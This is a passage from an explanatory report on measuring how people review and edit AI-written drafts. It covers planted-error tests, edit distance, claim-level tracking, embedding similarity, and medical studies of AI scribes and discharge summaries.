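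Scoring individual reviewers would take much longer. Buser and colleagues needed an average of 125 projected threats per screener for a reliability of 0.7, the usual minimum for comparing groups. They needed 214 for 0.8, the minimum they recommend when a score has consequences for the person. At the rate above, each reviewer would see about 37 planted errors a year. The numbers would differ for text, but most teams probably couldn't plant enough errors to score individuals reliably.

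### Objections

Adding errors to real documents is risky even with a block on release. If reviewers miss 40% of 97 planted errors, only the block can stop the 39 they missed. If the block fails 1% of the time, the chance that at least one error gets out is about one in three. The organisation creates this risk itself in return for an uncertain improvement in checking, although defenders can reply that reviewers already miss natural errors that nobody will ever remove. For medical notes and court filings, testing with invented documents seems clearly preferable.

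Reviewers may also feel that their employer is trying to trick them. Buser and colleagues mention that some airports reward or penalise screeners for their scores, which would make that feeling worse. Telling reviewers about the test in advance and reporting results only for the team both help. A team that can't collect enough errors to score individuals fairly has little reason to keep individual names in the results. Reviewers who stop trusting the drafts may also start rewriting correct ones, so the team should track time and false alarms as well as detection.

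Reviewers may hunt for tests, which is the most serious problem for the measurement. Riz à Porta and colleagues warn that screeners could learn to look for flaws in the projected images instead of looking for weapons. A reviewer might learn that planted errors are usually wrong numbers and stop checking qualifiers, or find the planted error and assume the rest of the draft is sound. Planting copies of the model's own errors and varying how many each draft contains (often none) would make hunting less rewarding. The team should also audit some finished documents for natural errors. If reviewers get better at catching planted errors but miss just as many natural ones, they have probably learned to pass the test.

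It is less of a problem if reviewers check every draft more carefully because any of them might contain a test. The detection rate is still accurate while the programme continues, but it may change after a three-month trial ends.

No organisation seems to have publicly reported planting errors in generated text during real work, although some may do so privately. The closest published proposal, in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026), is for AI companies to randomly sample AI-generated code and analyses and log whether a person reviewed each one, what defects it had, how severe they were, and whether anyone found them during review, before production or afterwards. This method uses natural errors and adds no risk. But a defect that nobody finds wouldn't appear in the log, so a company whose reviewers and users missed most defects could still have an excellent record.

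## Measuring what people change and keep

An organisation can use edit records for every document, because they require no planted errors and a program can quickly compare a draft with the final text. But these programs mostly count changes to characters or words, rather than changes to the claims that readers depend on.

### What to save

Measuring what reviewers change and keep requires the exact draft they first saw and the final text they approved. The draft has to be saved because running the model again later may produce different text. Missing records can also distort the results. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, the vendor's figure for retained words was available for only 960 of 7,545 AI-written notes. If doctors treated the other notes differently, the figures for the 960 would be misleading.

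Doctors left 143 of those 960 notes completely unchanged. The two texts can't show whether they read these notes and agreed with them or signed them unread. More detailed logs help with this:

- Timed keystrokes show the order of the changes, the pauses between them, and any wording that the reviewer tried and then undid.
- Pastes show which text came from elsewhere. Without them, a paragraph from a second AI tool would look like the analyst's own writing.
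- Source openings show which reports the analyst looked at, and when. If the analyst never opened the report on the transfer of parts, they can't have checked the word "confirmed" against it. If they did open it, they may still have missed the word "possible".

Some reviewers revise a draft by telling the model what to fix. Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues (2025), in *Editing with AI*, had nine eye doctors answer 144 questions about cataract surgery by writing from scratch, editing AI drafts directly, or instructing the model to revise its draft. Giving instructions took less effort but introduced errors. Someone who saw only the first draft and the final answer would blame the doctors for those errors, so the record should include each instruction and each intermediate draft.

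### Edit distance and retained text

Levenshtein distance is edit distance counted in single characters. A program computes it by filling in a grid. In this grid, "March" from the draft runs across the top and "May" from the final text runs down the side.

| | Start | M | a | r | c | h |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Start** | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| **M** | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| **a** | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
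| **y** | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Each number in the table is the distance between the part of "March" and the part of "May" reached so far. A step right deletes a letter, a step down inserts one, and each adds 1. A diagonal step adds nothing if the two letters match and 1 if the program has to substitute one for the other. The program enters the lowest total of the three steps. The bottom right corner holds the answer, which is 3, because changing "March" to "May" means replacing "r" with "y" and deleting "c" and "h".

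The other common measures are:

- Normalised distance = edits ÷ length of the longer text. For "March" and "May", this is 3/5, or 60%.
- Retained text by word = draft words still in the final text ÷ words in the draft.
- Retained text by claim = draft claims still in the final text ÷ claims in the draft.
- Characters added and characters removed, as two separate counts.
- Semantic change = 1 − cosine similarity between the embeddings of the two texts.

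The share of a draft that reviewers keep doesn't measure how much they add, so retention alone can make a draft seem nearly finished when it still needs substantial additions. In *Evaluation of an AI Scribe Tool in the Emergency Department*, doctors deleted 2,274 of 44,589 AI-written words and kept about 95%, but they also added 18,140 words, equal to 41% of the length of the drafts.

An embedding is a list of numbers, often several hundred, that a model calculates to represent the meaning of a text. Texts with similar meanings should get similar lists. Cosine similarity treats each list as an arrow and measures how closely the two arrows point in the same direction, with 1 for exactly the same direction. If the lists had only two numbers each, (3, 4) and (4, 3), both arrows would have a length of 5, and the similarity would be:

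(3 × 4 + 4 × 3) ÷ (5 × 5) = 0.96

The semantic change would then be 0.04, or 4%. Small, Austrian and colleagues (2025) used this measure alongside normalised distance in *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model*. When doctors edited AI-written summaries of hospital stays, the average normalised distance was 31.5% but the average semantic change was 2.4%. A low semantic change is poor evidence that the doctors mostly changed the style.

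### Small edits that reverse the meaning

Suppose a draft contains the sentence "The brigade has moved north." and the analyst inserts "not " before "moved". This takes four character edits, counting the space. The new sentence has 32 characters, so the normalised distance is 4/32, or 12.5%. If the sentence is part of a summary of 1,800 characters, the distance for the whole summary is 4/1,804, or about 0.2%. Retained text by word is 100%, because every word of the draft is still there. All these measures show little or no change, even though the sentence now means the opposite and the analyst has either corrected a serious error or introduced one.

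Semantic change can miss an added negation, even though the embeddings used to measure it are supposed to represent meaning. Cao (2025), in *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, gave nine embedding models the sentence "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity", a close paraphrase, and a negated version. Eight models rated the negated version as more similar to the original than the paraphrase was, and the ninth rated them equally similar. The negated version's similarity scores ranged from 0.93 to 0.97, so the measured semantic change would be at most 7%.

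The models do better than that example suggests. In a larger set of sentence pairs that people rated as nearly equivalent, the models placed the paraphrase closer than the negation 77% of the time. For pairs that people rated as roughly equivalent, they did so only about half the time. An editor's rewording will often be only roughly equivalent to the original.

Similarity scores may be even less useful for some other changes than for negation. In *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, Frias (2026) audited a check in a working AI system that was supposed to raise an alarm when a rewritten instruction no longer meant the same thing. It raised none for 56 changes that broke the meaning. One of them changed "withhold the study drug" to "administer the study drug", which scored 0.96 for similarity, although the alarm was set to go off only below 0.60. The scores were least useful for changes of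 quantity or unit and for weakened obligations, such as "must" becoming "should". Two of the errors in the analyst's summary, miles for kilometres and "confirmed" for "possible", are similar.

The test sets were small and came from one project, and some embedding models did better. When Frias compared reversals and paraphrases that shared the same number of words with the original, the best two models scored the paraphrase as closer in roughly 80% to 90% of comparisons. But no single threshold worked well, because the right one depended on how much of the wording had changed.

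Longer passages give a similar result. Adeola (2026), in *Focus On Facts*, took 8,327 passages, averaging about 116 words, and had a language model write two versions of each. One was a near-copy with a single fact altered, and the other kept all the facts but changed the style. A small embedding model gave the altered copies an average similarity of 0.99 and the faithful rewrites 0.83, which counts a false fact as about a 1% semantic change and a harmless restyling as about 17%. The faithful rewrites were about five times as long as the originals, which probably widened the gap. Adeola then trained the model to score the faithful version as more similar to the original, and it did so in 29% of cases, up from 0.4%. Training can therefore improve embeddings at this task, but an organisation shouldn't use them to decide which edits changed the facts.

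The opposite problem arises when an editor rewrites everything except the error. The summary reads "The shipment left port on 4 March." when the correct date is 14 March. One analyst changes this to "On 4 March, the vessel put to sea." Counted in whole words, ignoring capitals and punctuation, the edit distance is 8. The new sentence has eight words, so the normalised distance is 100%, but the date is still wrong. A second analyst types a "1" in front of the "4". This changes one word in seven, or 14%, and corrects the error. By edit distance, the first analyst seems far less reliant on the AI than the second.

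### Tracking claims

Claim-level tracking avoids both problems. A coder splits the draft into claims, looks for each one in the final text, and marks it as kept, changed or removed. Claims that appear only in the final text are marked as added. In the example, the analyst's edits might look like this:

| AI draft | Final text | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| The shipment left port on 4 March | The vessel put to sea on 14 March | Changed |
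| The site lies 40 miles from the border | The border is 40 miles from the site | Kept |
| The transfer of parts is "confirmed" | The transfer is "probable" | Changed |
| The port has two cranes | Nothing | Removed |
| Nothing | One report disputes that any transfer took place | Added |

If the analyst also kept the other 16 claims, retained text by claim is 17 out of 20, or 85%. The reworded sentence about the border counts as kept, and the date counts as changed even though only one character is different.

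The coder has to check the final claims against the ten reports to learn whether the edits were right, because the marks don't show this. That check would show that the date is now correct, "probable" is still too strong, and the distance is still wrong. An auditor with little time could use the marks to find the claims that the analyst kept and check those first, since they can still contain the model's errors.

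A change isn't proof that the model made a mistake, either. Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Feedback*, studied 30,000 patient encounters in which an AI product had drafted the notes from the conversation. They estimate that more than 45% of the notes that doctors edited contained at least one edit that the model's inputs didn't support. The doctor may have seen a test result or remembered something from another conversation. Coders should record whether each added claim comes from the ten reports or from somewhere else, because only claims from the reports can show that the model left something out.

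Jeong and colleagues divide edits, rather than text, into "atomic edits", the smallest changes that each serve a single intention, such as correcting an error, filling an omission, shortening, or adjusting how specific or confident a statement is. This helps when an analyst rewrites a sentence for two reasons at once. But a list of edits leaves out everything the analyst kept, so a retention rate can't be calculated from it.

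Coders also have to decide how finely to split the text. *Averaging Bias* (2026) used a language model to split the sentences in two collections of summaries and got an average of about five claims per sentence. If the analyst's summary has 15 sentences, splitting it this finely would give about 75 claims instead of 20. The same three errors would then be 4% of the claims instead of 15%, and the retention rate would change too. Organisations can compare rates only if they split texts in the same way.

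Splitting sentences into facts is slow. In *Multimodal Fact-Level Attribution for Verifiable Reasoning* (2026), two people started from a list that a model had proposed and took an average of 36 seconds per sentence. Resolving disagreements took another 48 seconds. At that pace, 15 sentences would take about 21 minutes, not including the time to read the final text or the reports.

A less laborious method is to have a program compare whole sentences. *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation* (2026) did this for 62,811 sections of medical notes and counted 216,199 dropped sentences, 52,542 replaced ones and 165,939 new ones, too many to code by hand. But a replaced sentence may contain five claims, only one of which changed, and a program may count a thoroughly reworded sentence as one dropped and one new. A sensible compromise is to run such counts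 on every document and track claims in a random sample. A language model can do the first pass, as one did when Jeong and colleagues extracted their edits, if people check some of its work.

Coders must also agree with each other, or the results will depend on who did the coding. Raw agreement is misleading here because most claims are kept, so two careless coders who mark nearly everything as kept will usually agree. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

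kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Suppose two coders each mark 85% of the draft's claims as kept, 10% as changed and 5% as removed. They would agree on about 74% by chance (0.85² + 0.10² + 0.05²). If they actually agree on 90%, kappa is only about 0.62.

Published figures for agreement between coders vary a lot. In *Structured Claim-Level Discourse Representations for Dense Health Narratives* (2026), coders reached 92% agreement on how to split the text into claims and average kappas of 0.76 to 0.83 on how to label those claims. Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, had eight coders label 713 edits to AI-written medical notes by what each edit concerned, such as medication, symptoms or certainty. Their kappa was 0.57, even after training and two rounds of practice,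 and they settled the remaining disagreements by discussion. Deciding whether a claim was kept may be easier than deciding what an edit was about, but some cases will always be doubtful. If the analyst changes "40 miles from the border" to "near the border", one coder may mark the claim as changed and another as removed. The coding rules should settle such cases in advance.

### What translation research contributes

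Translators were correcting machine output long before language models wrote summaries, and researchers have studied this work, known as post-editing, in detail. Snover, Dorr and colleagues (2006), in *A Study of Translation Edit Rate with Targeted Human Annotation*, introduced a measure that counts words and treats moving a phrase as a single edit:

translation edit rate = edits ÷ average number of words in the reference translations

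An edit is the insertion, deletion or substitution of one word, or a shift of a group of words to another place. Counting a shift as one edit makes the measure fairer to people who reorganise a text. In the restyled sentence about the shipment, which still has the wrong date, moving "on 4 March" to the front is one edit and the other changes take four. With the final text as the reference, the rate is 5/8, or 63%, instead of 100%.

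Snover and colleagues also showed how much the edit rate depends on the reference translation. When they compared machine translations with four translations that people had written independently, the rate was 49.6%. They then had editors change the machine's output only as much as necessary to make it fluent and give it the right meaning. Against these edited versions, the rate was only 33.5%. About a third of the original edit rate therefore came from differences that didn't need correcting.

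Snover and colleagues' editors had been coached to make as few changes as possible. Analysts have no reason to do this, so their edits include both corrections and matters of taste. To separate the two, an organisation could ask a second person to make only the necessary corrections to a sample of drafts, then compare those corrections with the analysts' edits. This would take a lot of time, since the editors in Snover and colleagues' study needed three to seven minutes per sentence.

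Translation researchers distinguish three kinds of effort in editing: the time it takes, the physical work of typing, and the thought required (reviewed in *Time Is Effort*, 2025). Edit distance and keystroke counts measure only the typing. An analyst may read three reports before changing "confirmed" to "possible", but the edit record will show only one replaced word. *Translator2Vec* (2019) cites earlier work that found edit rate to be a limited measure of thought and suggested using editing time instead.

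Researchers can use logs to divide the time further. In *Neural Machine Translation Quality and Post-Editing Performance* (2021), think time runs from the moment a translator enters a segment of text to the first edit. Some of the recorded times were so long that the translators must have been doing something else, and most of these interruptions fell within the think time. Pauses in typing are another common sign of thought. *Assessing Post-editing Effort in the English-Hindi Direction* (2021) reports an average of 31 pauses per segment when people translated from scratch and 12 when they edited machine output. Part of that drop may be due to people typing less when they edit, which gives them fewer opportunities to pause.

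When measuring reliance, the time a summary was open is most useful for ruling out careful checking. An analyst who had a 300-word summary open for ten seconds before approving it did not check it against ten reports. Longer times are harder to interpret, because an analyst who had it open for twenty minutes may have checked every claim or been away from the desk. Records of which source reports the analyst opened can help distinguish these cases.

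### Real edits and estimated edits

All these measures assume that somebody edited the draft. Some studies instead compare an AI draft with a text a person wrote independently, and describe the difference as the editing the draft would need. *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues, 2026) did this at Dartmouth with replies to patients' messages. The clinicians wrote their replies without AI drafts, and nobody edited the AI drafts.

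For each sentence of the clinician's reply, a language model looks for matching content in the AI draft. Sentences without a match count as expected additions, and whatever is left over in the draft counts as expected deletions. Suppose the clinician wrote four sentences and the AI ten, and two of them match. The draft covers 2/4 of the clinician's reply (recall), and 2/10 of the draft is useful (precision). The edit-F1 score combines the two:

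edit-F1 = 2 × 0.5 × 0.2 ÷ (0.5 + 0.2) = 0.29

On the study's public test set, the best commercial model, Gemini 2.5 Pro with a prompt listing the themes of good replies, scored 0.26. Seegmiller and colleagues interpret scores of this size as a 25% to 26% reduction in editing. But when they used one clinician's reply as the draft for another clinician, it scored only 0.24. By the same reasoning, a doctor would have to redo about three quarters of a competent colleague's reply. More likely, a message has several good answers, and a doctor who receives one of them will often send it with few changes.

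Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* reports that doctors may take longer to edit AI replies than to write their own. That may be true of long, poor drafts, but the study didn't time anyone, and the article leaves editing time to future work. The eye doctors in Sharma and colleagues' study did edit real drafts, and much of their editing adapted general answers to local practice and to what patients expected.

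Independent replies are still valuable because they show what people would have written without seeing the draft. In the Dartmouth data, clinicians asked about symptoms in 36% of their replies, while models without special prompts or training did so in 2%. An edit record alone wouldn't reveal a question that was missing from the draft and that the doctor also didn't think of. Independent replies could serve as the control group that a test of omissions needs if other clinicians edited AI drafts for similar messages.

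## What edit records show in medicine

The 31.5% figure for edits to AI-written hospital summaries is hard to interpret without knowing how much the same doctors would have changed in a colleague's summary. Small and colleagues measured edits to both kinds of summary at NYU Langone Health, a hospital system in New York.

### The NYU experiment

The researchers randomly chose 100 general medicine admissions from December 2023, each lasting four to eight days. The patients' own doctors had already written a summary of each stay. A tool from Epic, the company that makes the hospital's records software, wrote a second one. It used GPT-3.5 to summarise the notes in the patient's record and GPT-4 to combine these summaries. Both models are long out of date, so the quality of the drafts is a poor guide to what current tools produce, but the study's design is still instructive.

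Ten residents (doctors in specialist training) edited the summaries in random order, without knowing which came from the AI. They had ten minutes to read the patient's record and three minutes to edit each summary, limits meant to imitate a busy ward. They aimed to make each summary complete, concise, cohesive and "confabulation-free", meaning free of both hallucinations and ordinary mistakes.

| Average per summary | AI draft | Doctors' draft |
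|---|---|---|
| Words before editing | 282 | 226 |
| Words after editing | 237 | 207 |
| Normalised distance | 31.5% | 44.8% |
| Semantic change | 2.4% | 4.9% |
| Characters added | 197 | 359 |
| Characters removed | 396 | 422 |

Eight attending physicians (senior doctors), who also didn't know which was which, then compared the two edited summaries of each stay. Two of them rated each pair, for a total of 200 comparisons. On a scale from −10 to 10, they rated the edited AI versions 3 points better on completeness but about 1 point worse on confabulation. On confabulation, they preferred the doctors' version in 52 comparisons and the AI version in 19, and saw no difference in the other 129. Most of the 52 preferences were slight. The two versions did not differ significantly in conciseness, cohesion or overall quality.

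The summaries that residents edited less therefore had more errors, according to the attendings. Their ratings are imprecise, since the two raters of a pair gave exactly the same answer less than half the time.

### A better draft or a less critical reader

Light editing can mean that a draft was good or that its reader was uncritical. Small and colleagues favour the first explanation, concluding that the AI summaries were closer to the standard than the doctors' summaries and that the tool was feasible to introduce. The completeness ratings support this explanation, and so do the kinds of edit residents made. They added much less to the AI drafts than to the doctors' drafts, as one would expect if the AI drafts already contained most of what a summary needs.

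The comparison favoured the AI in two ways. The research team had spent six weeks developing a prompt to meet the standard the residents used when editing, while the patients' doctors had presumably written their summaries without that standard in mind. The AI drafts were also 25% longer, so the same number of edits was a smaller percentage of the draft. Residents made an average of 617 character edits to an AI draft and 782 to a doctor's draft, a difference that was not statistically significant.

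The confabulation ratings fit the second reading, in which a fluent and well-organised draft made residents less critical. Small and colleagues call their result the first evidence that AI drafts may lead doctors short of time to make more documentation errors. They list automation bias (the tendency to accept a machine's output too readily) as one possible cause, alongside the model's training, the prompt, the way the tool processed the notes and the study design. The attendings attributed many of the confabulations to awkward wording and events in the wrong order. The tool wrote from summaries of summaries, which often confused the chronology. Newer models can read much longer records, so they don't need this step.

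The experiment can't separate the two readings because nobody counted the errors in the drafts before the residents edited them. Suppose the attendings found an average of one error in the edited AI summaries and half an error in the edited doctors' summaries. The AI drafts might have started with two errors and the doctors' drafts with one, in which case the residents corrected half the errors in each and were equally careful with both. Or both might have started with one error, in which case the residents corrected half of those in the doctors' drafts and none in the AI drafts, and so were less critical of the AI. Both readings can also be true at once, since a draft may be more complete and still make its reader less careful.

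The residents didn't know who had written each summary, so they can't have gone easy on the AI drafts out of trust in AI unless they guessed which ones were AI-written. Small and colleagues acknowledge that they may have guessed. The AI drafts varied much less in length than the doctors' drafts, which could have revealed their source. In ordinary work, a doctor knows that an AI wrote the draft, and knowing this may have an effect that the experiment couldn't measure.

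A doctor in ordinary work also usually knows the patient. In *Advancing Toward Clinical Deployment of AI-Generated Discharge Summaries*, a commentary published with the study, Subramanian and Rosner (2025) accept that a realistic test needed some time limit. But they suggest that ten minutes with an unfamiliar patient's record may have been too short to notice subtle errors. If so, some errors remained because the doctors couldn't find them under those conditions, not because they relied too much on the draft. The limits were the same for both kinds of summary, so they explain the difference in confabulation only if the AI's errors were more numerous or harder to find. Subramanian and Rosner also ask whether doctors who edit AI drafts for years will start to write like the AI and make the same errors, which no short experiment can show.

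### Editing in routine use

Doctors edit notes about their own patients when they use an AI scribe, software that listens to a consultation and drafts a note. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* reports a pilot at UC Davis Health in California, where 31 volunteer doctors created 7,545 notes this way in July and August 2024. In the 960 notes with edit data, the doctors changed a median of 9.0% of the words, and averages for individual doctors ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%. They left 14.9% of these notes untouched.

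The vendor counted added words as changes and divided the total by the length of the final note, so the 9% isn't quite the share of the AI's text that doctors altered. A doctor who kept all 200 words of a draft and added 50 would have changed 20% by this measure. Additions can make up most of the editing, as they did in *Evaluation of an AI Scribe Tool in the Emergency Department*.

The missing notes are a bigger problem. The paper's abstract presents the 9.0% as a figure for all the AI-created notes, but it covers only 13% of them. Technical problems at the vendor caused the gap, and nobody reported whether they affected some doctors more than others. Family and internal medicine supplied 97% of the notes with data, while dermatology, gynaecology and endocrinology supplied none. With doctors' averages so far apart, the median depends heavily on whose notes the vendor captured. If the 960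 notes were typical, about 1,100 of the 7,545 were untouched. With no assumption about the missing notes, the untouched share could be anywhere from 2% to 89%:

lowest = 143 ÷ 7,545 = 2%

highest = (143 + 6,585) ÷ 7,545 = 89%

The extremes are implausible, but comparing the notes with and without edit data by doctor, specialty, date and length would be a reasonable first check on whether the 960 notes are typical.

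Researchers can also create gaps in edit records by excluding data. *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation* started with 98,311 pairs of drafts and final sections and dropped 35,500 because the clinician's text was empty or the clinician's specialty was missing. An empty final section may mean that the clinician rejected the whole draft, in which case dropping the pair removes the heaviest kind of edit.

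*Consumer-to-Clinical Language Shifts in Ambient AI Draft Notes and Clinician-Finalized Documentation* (2026) also found differences between clinicians. It grouped 207 of them by how much they changed the lay and clinical terms in their drafts. Most (175) made moderate changes, and 28 made far larger ones, probably by restructuring whole drafts. The other four changed none of these terms in any section, which a hospital-wide average would not show.

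The UC Davis pilot also provides evidence that heavy editing doesn't necessarily mean bad drafts. The doctors separately assessed 356 drafts and found omissions in 18% and hallucinations in 11.5%. They judged that 5.3% contained an error that risked serious harm if left uncorrected. The ear, nose and throat specialists gave a perfect score to all 26 drafts they assessed. Yet in their 21 notes with edit data, they changed a median of 34.4% of the words, about four times as much as the family doctors, who did report errors. The specialists' edits were probably mostly additions or matters of style, though there were only three of them, and the assessed notes weren't necessarily the ones with edit data.

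### What doctors change, and why

To learn what edits consist of, Guo and colleagues read 200 edited notes from 73 clinicians in 33 specialties at the University of California, Irvine. The table gives the share of the 713 edited passages that involved each kind of content. One passage could involve several kinds.

| Content | Share of edited passages | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tests and procedures | 40.0% | "EEG not done" deleted |
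| Symptoms | 30.3% | "Cramping" to "Cramping at night" |
| Medication | 27.3% | "Keppra one pump" to "Keppra 500 mg" |
| Diagnosis | 25.9% | "Epilepsy" to "refractory focal epilepsy" |
| Lay or technical wording | 7.2% | "Pain" to "myalgia" |
| Certainty | 4.1% | "Due to" to "likely due to" |

Most of these edits changed clinical content rather than just style. Some appear to correct serious errors. Keppra, for example, is an epilepsy drug, and its dose is not measured as "one pump". Other clinicians changed a hospital admission to an emergency department visit, or replaced a firm diagnosis of a muscle disease with a suspected drug reaction after a negative test.

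But the categories don't separate corrections to the draft from details the doctor added, and "at night" may have been only an added detail. Guo and colleagues had no recordings of the consultations and didn't check whether the drafts or the edits were right, so some edits could have introduced errors. They also sampled only notes that clinicians had edited, so their results can't show what errors remained in unedited notes.

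In *Clinicians' rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes*, Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026) interviewed 30 clinicians at the same institution, most of them frequent users of an AI scribe, about why they edited its drafts. Twenty-six mentioned making notes more professional or quicker to review; 25 mentioned billing, legal protection or matching claims to the evidence; and 25 mentioned adding detail that their specialty required. Only 17 mentioned correcting inaccuracies such as transcription mistakes, but some of these were alarming, including a case where the AI had recorded a spouse's transplant as the patient's own.

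The other reasons produce edits even when the draft is accurate. One clinician writes "low suspicion for lupus" instead of "it's not lupus" for legal protection in case the diagnosis changes. An oncologist adds details of the consent discussion because billing rules require them. An edit count would not distinguish these changes from corrections to a faulty draft.

Jeong and colleagues show what can happen when developers assume that edits are simply corrections. They took AI-written hospital summaries, had a language model edit them to match the content and style of doctors' summaries, and trained smaller models on the results. The trained models began to add statements that the patients' notes didn't support. Nurse practitioners compared summaries for ten patients and judged the original models' versions better supported for eight of them. When the researchers removed the unsupported edits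 before training, the trained models did as well as the originals or better for nine of the ten. The test was very small and the edits were simulated, but the result fits the finding that many real edits contain information the model never had.

### When doctors can ignore the draft

Edit percentages usually leave out drafts that doctors rejected completely, but a pilot at Stanford counted them. Between August and October 2025, a tool built on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro emailed 11 hospital doctors a daily draft summary for each of their patients, which they could ignore. TechTarget's *Agentic AI discharge summaries linked to safety, clinician wellbeing* reports that the doctors used AI text in the final summary for 57% of 384 discharges.

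That 57% is a rate of use and doesn't measure how much of each draft the doctors kept, so a discharge summary with one borrowed sentence counts the same as one copied whole from the draft. In feedback on 100 drafts, doctors reported omissions in 25%, inaccuracies in 20% and hallucinations in 2%, and rated 88% as having no potential for harm. The doctors in Kahl and colleagues' study of AI chart summaries also reported missing information more often than hallucinations.

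The feedback came from 88 of the 219 drafts that doctors used but only 12 of the 165 that they didn't. If doctors ignored some drafts because they were poor, the error rates for all drafts would be higher than these. (They may also have ignored good drafts because they had already written their own summary.)

TechTarget quotes the paper on the pilot as adding that the omissions "were identifiable during physician review". The feedback can't show that this is true of omissions in general, because it contains only the ones that doctors identified. These included competing diagnoses and plans for stable chronic conditions. A missing diagnosis, like the missing dissent in the analyst's summary, would be easy to overlook for anyone who didn't already have it in mind.

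Stanford University's *AI eases burden of hospital discharge summaries* describes one draft that received a rating of likely moderate harm. The draft mentioned a switch from intravenous to oral antibiotics but left out that the patient had finished the treatment course and was taking the tablets only as prevention, for an unrelated condition. Independent reviewers later decided that the omission posed no risk. Drafts also filled gaps in doctors' knowledge. April Liang, a hospital doctor and one of the researchers, recalls a draft that drew attention to a patient's anaemia, which wasn't the reason for the stay but was something the patient's regular doctors needed to know about. An edit record would show the sentence about anaemia as retained text, and retaining it was a good decision.

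*AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* (Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-4 drafts with the replies clinicians finally sent. It covered 919 replies to patients, sent by 100 clinicians at a hospital in Groningen, the Netherlands, between March and June 2024. For each message, clinicians could start from the draft or a blank page. They started from the draft in 529 cases (58%), but only 227 of those replies matched at least 10% of the draft by the study's main measure of overlap. Clinicians may therefore have made real use of a draft in 25% of all replies, rather than 58%.

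Even the 25% is uncertain, because the researchers used two standard scores for shared words and the results conflict. For the 302 replies that supposedly matched less than 10% of the draft, the median was 1% on one score and 58% on the other. Both scores compare single words, and the drafts and replies were of broadly similar length, so it is hard to see how both can be right. If the higher score is correct, many of these clinicians kept much of the draft.

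A third measure, the percentage of "words adjusted", is the difference in length between the draft and the reply, divided by the length of the draft. By this measure, a clinician who replaced every word of a 50-word draft with 50 others would have adjusted 0%. An example from the study shows why the wording matters as well as the length. A patient planned to send a stool sample after a norovirus infection. The draft recommended waiting until three weeks after the symptoms, but the clinician told the patient to wait four weeks after the virus.

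Using a draft didn't save significant time overall. Clinicians who kept at least 10% of the draft took a median of 153 seconds per message, compared with 157 for those who started from a blank page. The clinicians who used drafts spent less time writing but more time reading before they began. Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues conclude that the results suggest safe use, but they didn't count errors in the sent replies. Neither a 58% rate of use nor heavy editing is evidence that the replies were right.

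### What doctors say about checking

Edit records don't show whether a doctor checked a draft, so researchers sometimes ask doctors directly. *Trusted but Not Fully Verified* (Stoiacovici, Tănase and colleagues, 2026) surveyed staff at a large hospital in Timișoara, Romania, in early 2026. Of the 126 respondents, 56 used AI for clinical documents at least once a week, mostly ChatGPT and mostly for discharge and referral letters. These users said they checked an average of 70.3% of outputs line by line before putting them in the record, and 64.3% of them had found at least one error that could have affected a patient's care.

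The Romanian users didn't fully check 30% of outputs, and the UC Davis doctors left 15% of notes untouched. These figures come from different people, tools and tasks, so they don't show that doctors edit more than they check. A doctor can also check a note without editing it, or add a test result at the end without reading the rest.

The 70.3% may also be too high, since people tend to overstate how conscientious they are, and few keep count. Stanford University reports that doctors in its pilot thought the tool saved them more than ten minutes per summary, while the records system's logs showed three minutes at most. This gives some reason for caution about doctors' impressions of their own work. Estimating time saved is different from reporting checks, but both rely on memory.

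Users who trusted AI output more said they checked less of it (a correlation of −0.31). Those who had found a serious error said they checked 74% of outputs, compared with 64% for the others. Stoiacovici and colleagues suggest that finding errors makes people more careful, but it is just as plausible that people who check more find more errors. If so, some of the users who had never found a serious error had not looked closely enough.

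None of the studies here compared what doctors said about checking drafts with what the same doctors did. A hospital could do this by asking doctors how many drafts they had checked that week and comparing their answers with the logs.

### An edit percentage with and without an error check

Suppose four doctors each receive a 300-word draft with four errors, and an independent reviewer later compares their final notes with the recording and the patient's record. (All the numbers are invented.)

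| Doctor | Words changed | Errors corrected | New errors | Errors in the final note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 2% | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| C | 40% | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 40% | 1 | 1 | 4 |

Without the reviewer, the hospital has only the amount of editing in the second column. It can't tell A from B or C from D, and a manager who took light editing as a sign of overreliance would worry about A and praise D. With the reviewer, the hospital can use the second column to measure work. A and C produced equally accurate notes, but C changed twenty times as many words. C may have added valuable detail or may need a draft in a different style.

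Even without an error check, an edit percentage can show that something has changed. If a doctor's average falls from 20% to 2% while the model stays the same, the cause is worth investigating. The UC Davis team suggests tracking trends in untouched and heavily edited notes for early signs that doctors are becoming less vigilant. But a fall after a model update is ambiguous, like the NYU result, because either better drafts or less careful reading would produce it.

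Errors have to be checked independently of the edits, and preferably by someone other than the doctor who signed the note. At UC Davis and Stanford, the doctors who used the drafts also reported the errors, so the error rate left out any errors they overlooked. The Coalition for Health AI's *Testing and Evaluation (T&E) Framework* instead recommends expert review against professional transcripts, and a safety review whenever a finished note contains an error that could cause moderate or severe harm. It sets no universal limit for an acceptable error rate. Transcripts also leave out what the doctor saw in an examination or read in the patient's record.

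Checking notes for errors before and after human review can show that the review works well. *For the record*, a review, cites research on notes from speech recognition in which human review reduced clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. The percentage of edits alone could not have shown this reduction. The result may not apply to notes written by language models, because their errors usually read well and may be harder to notice than a misheard word, which often makes no sense in its sentence.

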